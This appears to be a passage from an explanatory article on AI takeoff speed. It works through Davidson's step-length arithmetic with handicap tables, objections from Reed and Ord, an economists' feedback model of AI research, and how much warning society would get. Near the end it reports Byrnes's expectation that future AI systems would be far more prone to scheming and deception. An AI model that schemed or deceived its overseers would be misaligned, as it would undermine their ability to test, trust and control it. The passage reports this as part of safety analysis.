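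Developers could have AI write a large and varied set of examples for every new technique, or find training methods that need fewer examples. They could also avoid needing these examples by keeping to familiar techniques, but then they would miss out on better ones. Each of these options would slow progress.

Davidson doubts that either problem would stop progress from accelerating. Losing human data makes each step beyond the first human-level system harder by about the same amount. If every step takes 50 percent longer, each can still take less time than the one before.

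To test this, suppose that without any handicap the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the last. All the steps together then take

12 + 8.4 + 5.9 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months.

Now suppose that a handicap multiplies the length of the first step by *h*, and that the handicap itself grows by a factor *g* from each step to the next. The total becomes

12*h* / (1 − 0.7*g*) months,

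provided that 0.7*g* is less than 1. If *g* reaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43, the growing handicap cancels out the acceleration and every step takes as long as the last. Here are the results in months, with a few other possibilities:

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 40 |
| First step takes half as long again | 18 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 46 |
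| Every step takes half as long again | 18 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 60 |
| The same, but the handicap grows 1.2 times per step | 18 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 112.5 |
| The same, but it grows 1.43 times per step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |
| Six months added to every step | 18 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 8.9 | no limit |

In his summary, Davidson says the handicap applies equally to every step, as in the third row, but in his detailed argument he calls it a one-time slowdown, which is closer to the second row. For example, once developers have training methods that can master a new technique from a few papers, the paradigm tax does not slow them again. Progress accelerates in both cases.

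A growing handicap would have to become very large to end the acceleration. If it grew 1.43 times per step, it would be about 35 times as large after ten steps. Losing human data probably can't create a handicap that large, because once nothing people have written helps with the latest techniques, there is no more useful human data to lose.

The handicap could still grow over the first few steps. The first technique an AI invents will probably resemble the transformer, so much of what people have written will still apply to it, but less will apply to the technique after that. Davidson also says he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. But in this example, a handicap that started at 50 percent would only have to grow by about 11 percent per step to stretch 40 months to 80. If each step naturally took 0.9 times as long as the last, instead of 0.7,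 the same growth would end the acceleration.

The last row shows a different problem. Each step includes a fixed delay of six months, so no step can take less time than that, however clever the AI becomes. Progress speeds up at first and then settles at just under two steps a year. Davidson's argument therefore works if the handicap lengthens each step by the same percentage, but not if it adds the same number of months. He has a partial answer, because a company that automates its own research can see where its AI fails and create new exercises straight away, without waiting for data from outside.

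He concedes that a shortage of computing power could also block the explosion. Some software improvements work well only when developers also use more computing power for training. If software progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, he thinks the explosion could very plausibly fail. He treats this as separate from a shortage of data, and it could occur at any level of ability.

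### Why the steps might not get shorter

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, expects many delays that AI can't overcome by thinking alone. In his example, every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates their work and answers the AI's questions. Reed suspects that collecting enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use it would fail, and that developers would then have to learn how to handle this new kind of data. Transformer reports that he expects such delays to lengthen takeoff by several years.

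Making chips isn't part of a software intelligence explosion, so the TSMC example doesn't affect Davidson's main argument. Reed's other examples, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of research projects, are more relevant. He also thinks even a very good automated researcher would be bad at inventing new paradigms. If so, AI might depend on people for the new learning methods it needs to overcome the paradigm tax.

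Delays like Reed's would matter more once AI had to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience per job. He guesses that AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. But the recorded experience would all come from the same four months, so it would include a recession only if one occurred then. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never lived through a business cycle or a serious conflict at work. He thinks it could need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to become competent at a senior level.

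He also doubts that the steps of AI research will get shorter. According to 80,000 Hours, he finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks AI's improvement of AI probably won't cause one. Even if AI could do everything that human researchers do, progress might level off as systems became more complex or approached fundamental limits. He says most people expect progress to level off eventually, so the question is whether it speeds up first.

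Ord objects to the 0.7 in the step calculation. If rising complexity made each step take 1.1 times as long as the last, the first three would take 12, 13.2 and 14.5 months, and there would be no acceleration for a data shortage to interrupt. This slowdown resembles Bengio's wall, except that it isn't tied to human level. Progress could flatten while AI was still worse than good researchers, or long after it had passed them.

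### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham's team of nine economists studied whether AI research can keep accelerating without more people or hardware. Takeoff models like theirs start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can train a model of a given ability with less computation. From 2019 to 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold.

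They describe each link in the process by an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. Existing algorithms can affect the discovery of new ones directly, by making further ideas easier or harder to find. They also have an indirect effect, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

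(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on discovery) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on ability is 0.8 and the effect of ability on discovery is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so with people and hardware held constant, the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes more useful in research and the effect of ability on discovery rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and the growth rate rises even without more people or hardware.

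This model treats ability as a single number with no special point for human level, but it can still represent the disagreement between the two views. On the non-event view, the effect of algorithms on ability stays the same as AI passes people, while on the slowdown view it falls there because human data runs out. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is probably close to constant, because multiplying computing power by a given factor has added about the same number of points to Epoch's index across a very wide range. But that index depends heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about an ability like research judgement.

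To estimate the strength of the feedback, they also measure ability on Epoch's index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, about three-fifths of what is needed. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and gains of 15 percent would multiply it by about four.

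The estimate of 9 percent is uncertain because it relies on how much engineers say AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to two times as productive, while Anthropic reported about four times for Claude Mythos Preview. Data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research would help make the estimate more precise, but they publish almost none. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out it reaching the threshold soon.

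The feedback also requires only the abilities used in AI research. AI could improve faster and faster at writing code and optimising algorithms while a lack of data kept it near human level in most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The slowdown view and the non-event view would then each be right about different tasks.

Even in AI research, acceleration could be a short spurt. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each costing $50 million, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that part reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to $50.5 million. The total can't fall below $50 million until the other part improves too. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that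 helps to pick apples, and cites several researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. Such a spurt could look like the start of a takeoff and then fade at a point that depends on the remaining work, not on the level of human ability.

Revenue could also create a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so a company's AI progress could keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone would not sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one within research.

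### How much warning people would get

Societies usually learn to handle a dangerous technology from its early failures. Ord gives the examples of cars and guns, where people encountered weaker versions first and learned from harms they could manage. Takeoff speed affects how much time people have to learn this way before AI is powerful enough that a failure could be irreversible.

If Cotton-Barratt is right about both the slowdown and what follows it, people would have several years with systems near human level. They would use these systems widely, see them fail and have time to write rules. On the non-event view, progress wouldn't slow at the top of the human range, so people would have to see those warning failures while AI was still moving through the range. That could also take years if the range is wide. But on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, models went from below a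 skilled researcher to far above one in 11 months.

If progress accelerates, most of the warning time would come at the beginning. In the example with no handicap, the first two steps take just over half of the 40 months, and all the steps after the fifth take less than seven months combined. If a data shortage makes every step 50% longer, it adds 20 months, about ten of them in the first two steps. Most of the extra time would therefore come while AI was still close to human level and people had the best chance of understanding what it was doing.

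Ord worries that five years' worth of progress in a single year would skip the smaller failures that might otherwise lead to new laws or safety work. It would also give companies a stronger reason to race and less reason to stop for tests. At a steady pace, a company that starts a year behind the leader stays about a year behind, but if the leader's progress accelerates, the same company could soon be many years' worth of progress behind.

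Byrnes expects almost no warning. Systems of the new kind would seem unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, and their developers might not release one before then. They wouldn't need revenue to pay for large data centres, and their engineers would have easier ways to improve the system than preparing it for customers. People would have had years of experience with language models by then, but Byrnes expects the new systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception. He thinks even a deliberate effort to slow down would gain months at best.

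A plateau in language models would not show how soon this might happen, since Byrnes considers 10 or 20 years more than enough time to invent a new method and scale it up. He wants researchers to work out how to test and control such systems while the method still looks irrelevant. He thinks they can begin now because, if the new method resembles the brain's, they already have brains to study.
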